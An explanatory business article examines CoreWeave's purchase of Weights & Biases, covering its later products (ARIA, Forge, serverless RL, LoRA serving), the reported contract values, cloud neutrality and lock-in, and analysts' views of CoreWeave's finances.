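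A team on Amazon's cloud would still see its chart stop, and the tracker would still have recorded how busy each GPU was, but the team wouldn't get an alert from Mission Control. The two systems share a short message about which machine failed and when, in a format that two independent companies could have agreed on. Common ownership probably made the feature quicker to build, but it's hard to argue that it required a billion-dollar purchase.

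### From recording experiments to running them

In September and October 2025, CoreWeave announced that it was buying three more software companies. OpenPipe made tools for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and learns to favour what scored well. Marimo made notebook software, which lets programmers keep code and its results in one document. Monolith made AI software for engineers who test physical products such as cars.

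OpenPipe fitted most closely with Weights & Biases. Reinforcement learning needs a running model to attempt tasks, a record of the attempts, a way to score them and GPUs to retrain the model. Weave already handled the recording and scoring, and CoreWeave had the GPUs. CoreWeave now sells the combination as Serverless RL, for which customers pay by use without reserving machines. Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Launches Unified Agentic AI Capabilities* (2026) reported that in May 2026 CoreWeave packaged Serverless RL with its inference service and Weave so that an AI agent's failures in real use could feed back into its training. The package also let general-purpose coding agents read a team's Weights & Biases data and start experiments themselves.

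CoreWeave's own agent, ARIA (AI Research and Iteration Agent), followed on 29 June and works inside Weights & Biases. According to Riley's *CoreWeave debuts ARIA agent to automate AI research in Weights & Biases* (2026), ARIA can read thousands of runs in minutes and present its findings in charts and reports that the whole team can see. It can also form a hypothesis, launch an experiment to test it, evaluate the result and recommend the next experiment. Given the 20 fine-tuning runs from the earlier support-message example, ARIA might identify the middle learning rate as the best and try values on either side of it.

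The latest step was CoreWeave Forge, which launched on 30 September 2026 and combined these products in one environment. According to CoreWeave's website (2026), Forge now contains W&B Models, the registry, ARIA, notebooks, inference and several kinds of serverless training. Monolith remained separate from Forge.

Keith Townsend, an enterprise technology adviser, watched CoreWeave demonstrate Forge in October. In The CTO Advisor's *CoreWeave's Second Trick* (2026), he wrote that none of the capabilities was "particularly novel" and that the interesting part was the attempt to remove the manual work between them. He had not tested whether Forge saved time. In his own experiments, he had seen a model's scores improve while the model got worse. An agent that runs more experiments against the wrong measure will reach the wrong answer sooner.

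Townsend was most impressed by how CoreWeave serves fine-tuned models. The company supports low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For example, if one of the model's tables of weights has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA instead trains two narrow tables, one of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Multiplying the two gives a table of the original size, which is added to the original weights.

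Because adapters are so small, a provider can keep one copy of the original model in memory and apply each customer's adapter to that customer's requests. Customers can then share GPUs and pay per token (a word or part of a word). Townsend had found that the big cloud providers' managed services often required him to reserve machines for a customised model, even when it was idle.

### "Hundreds of millions" in cloud contracts

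In February 2026 CoreWeave said that Weights & Biases customers had brought its cloud business "hundreds of millions" of dollars in total contract value in the second half of 2025. Total contract value is the amount a signed contract should bring in over its whole term. CoreWeave records this value as revenue only as it delivers the computing, and it has to buy the chips first.

The table shows three amounts that would all count as "hundreds of millions", on the assumption that contracts last four years. CoreWeave's backlog, the contracted revenue it had yet to earn, was $66.8 billion at the end of 2025.

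| Assumed TCV | Share of the backlog | Revenue per year over four years | Compared with 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.3% | $50 million | 1.0% |
| $500 million | 0.7% | $125 million | 2.4% |
| $900 million | 1.3% | $225 million | 4.4% |

These sums are useful for a business whose own revenue was probably $50 million to $100 million, but they are tiny compared with the backlog.

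It's also unclear which companies CoreWeave counted as Weights & Biases customers. OpenAI and Meta were both on Weights & Biases' customer list when CoreWeave bought it, and in September 2025 they signed contracts with CoreWeave worth up to $6.5 billion and $14.2 billion respectively. CoreWeave must have left those out, or the total would have been in the tens of billions. Presumably it counted deals in which it judged that Weights & Biases had played some part.

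Even a careful count wouldn't prove that the acquisition caused the sales. A company that trains many models is likely both to use an experiment tracker and to need more GPUs, whoever owns the tracker. Better evidence would be a list of first-time cloud customers who came through Weights & Biases, or a comparison with similar companies that used a different tracker.

CoreWeave was still short of GPUs. Nitin Agrawal, its finance chief, said in CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that several customers wanted each GPU it brought online. If that was already true in late 2025, the contracts with Weights & Biases customers may have spread CoreWeave's revenue over more buyers without increasing it much.

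On the same call, chief executive Michael Intrator argued that the deal would help cross-selling but gave no figure. He said CoreWeave's development services had a broader set of customers than its core cloud, and that "the developers building AI applications today are the AI cloud infrastructure customers of tomorrow". He also announced that the platform had tracked its billionth training run, a sign of heavy use, though the runs could have taken place on any cloud.

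CoreWeave said customers had signed up for managed inference worth more than $100 million a year, up from $1 million a few months earlier, and it expected at least $250 million by the end of 2026. Some of those customers may have come through Weights & Biases. CoreWeave's backlog had reached $132.5 billion by the end of September, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). It had almost doubled in nine months, and contracts on the scale reported in February could explain very little of that increase.

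### How independent is Weights & Biases?

CoreWeave owns all of Weights & Biases, which therefore has no legal independence. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog* calls Weights & Biases a "unit".

The Weights & Biases brand has survived but covers less than it did. In Forge's menu, only the experiment tracker still carries the name. The registry, once part of W&B Models, is now called "Registry", and Weave doesn't appear, although its functions partly overlap with those of a new tool called Agent Lens. CoreWeave's own executives now also speak for the product. Chen Goldberg, its head of product and engineering, spoke for ARIA, and Jean English, its marketing chief, spoke for Forge. This suggests that CoreWeave's managers now decide where the product goes, though it doesn't mean that Lukas Biewald and his co-founders have left.

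Most of the additions since 2025 use computing power, and an independent tracker company would have had less reason to build them. Inference and serverless training run on CoreWeave's GPUs. ARIA encourages teams to run more experiments, which require more GPUs. Researchers may want this, but it also benefits CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, and customers might keep that in mind when ARIA suggests another experiment.

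The independence that CoreWeave promised was neutrality between clouds. When the deal closed, it said that customers could choose "any deployment option, any infrastructure provider, and any foundation model, framework, or protocol". It hasn't dropped the promise, and in October 2026 English said that the development loop "should be open to different models, different frameworks, different clouds" (Faye, 2026, *CoreWeave makes the case for an open, full-stack AI cloud*). Forge's price list and login are separate from those for renting infrastructure, which fits with selling the tools to people who rent their GPUs elsewhere.

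How far the promise reaches depends on the feature:

| Feature | Does it need CoreWeave's cloud? |
|---|---|
| Experiment tracking | No. It records runs from any provider's machines |
| Alerts about failing hardware | Yes. They come from Mission Control |
| W&B Inference and serverless training | Yes for the model itself, though the application that calls it can run anywhere |
| A finished LoRA adapter | No. The customer can take the file to another provider |
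| ARIA's analysis of past runs | Apparently not, since it reads data the tracker already holds |

CoreWeave has kept the old product open and added new ones that work only, or best, on its own machines. This doesn't break its promise as worded, but a team on another cloud now gets a smaller share of what Weights & Biases offers than it did in 2025. That share will keep shrinking if CoreWeave continues to build this way.

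Leaving Weights & Biases is a separate problem from leaving CoreWeave's cloud. The CTO Advisor rates how much control a customer keeps over each layer of a provider's service. Townsend raised his rating of CoreWeave's inference because a customer can point both the adapter and the application at another provider without rebuilding them. He rated experiment tracking, the registry, evaluation and ARIA "Ceded", meaning that CoreWeave makes the decisions. A team's experiment history and test sets build up in Forge, he wrote, and "they don't move when the GPUs do". English's answer about openness doesn't address this, since a tool can accept data from every cloud and still be hard to leave. However, any tracker gets harder to leave as records build up, and this was true of Weights & Biases before CoreWeave bought it.

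The records are also sensitive because they can show what a company is training, how well it's going and how much hardware it uses. Some of Weights & Biases' customers compete with each other or with CoreWeave, and CoreWeave's own marketing could worry them. In May 2025 it announced that the acquisition "provides actionable insight into AI's highest-impact uses across the industry", and Riley reported its claim that powering large training jobs had given it visibility into how leading labs work. Both statements could refer to general patterns of use, and neither is evidence that CoreWeave looks at customers' private records. Customers who don't want to trust CoreWeave with their data can keep it on their own servers, an option that Weights & Biases offered long before the sale and that the promise of "any deployment option" should cover.

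Customers of Neptune, a rival tracker, fared worse. OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune in December 2025, and Neptune announced that it would wind down its service to outside customers within months. OpenAI wanted the tool for its own research, whereas CoreWeave wants Weights & Biases to bring in developers who don't yet rent from it. CoreWeave therefore has a commercial reason to keep basic tracking working on other companies' machines, and customers can probably rely on that more than on a press release statement. That reason doesn't apply to every new feature, however.

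### Does the software make CoreWeave more than a renter of GPUs?

Analysts were still asking this in the autumn of 2026. Vellante (2026), in *CoreWeave's next test*, drew on 13 long interviews with CoreWeave's customers and with companies that had evaluated it. He concluded that the shortage of GPUs "opens the door" and that performance, cost and the experience of operating the service give customers reasons to stay. Some trials never became contracts, and customers' other applications still depended heavily on the biggest cloud providers. Thirteen interviews can show what some buyers think about, but not how common each view is. Vellante's company also broadcast from CoreWeave's conference that autumn. His findings are fairly encouraging for CoreWeave, but the reasons he gives for staying have more to do with running a good cloud than with owning Weights & Biases.

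Townsend of The CTO Advisor was more sceptical about how long any advantage would last. He had called companies like CoreWeave "one-trick ponies" and now granted that CoreWeave had a second trick. But he thought Amazon, Microsoft or Google could copy it, and that the trouble of switching would not protect CoreWeave for long. (The Futurum Group's events business paid part of his travel costs to the demonstration.) The Futurum Group's own analysts were more optimistic. Their *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* (2026) argued that providers with software, power and a strong supply chain can earn more durable returns than those that offer only capacity. That may be right, but it combines three advantages, and power and supply mattered most in 2026.

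In August 2026, everything CoreWeave sold beyond GPUs, including storage, ordinary processors, networking and software, was bringing in more than $400 million a year. That was about 4% of its revenue, if the second quarter's $2.6 billion is multiplied by four. CoreWeave had also just raised its prices by about 25%, and Agrawal gave strong demand as a reason. Customers have few alternatives when a company can raise prices like that, so nobody can tell whether they would stay for the software until GPUs are easy to find.

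The software also cannot yet cover much of CoreWeave's largest costs. In the third quarter of 2026, Dina reported, CoreWeave had revenue of $3.66 billion and operating income of $207 million, but it paid $846 million in interest and had a net loss of $709 million. Even if the whole $400 million a year were profit, it would cover only about an eighth of CoreWeave's interest at that rate.

In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to a much bigger deal, to buy one of its suppliers. It offered about $9 billion in stock for Core Scientific, which owned data centres that CoreWeave leased, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down that October. By then CoreWeave was developing its first purpose-built data-centre campus, in New Jersey, Converge Digest reported. In August 2026 CoreWeave expected the first site it had built itself to open later that year.
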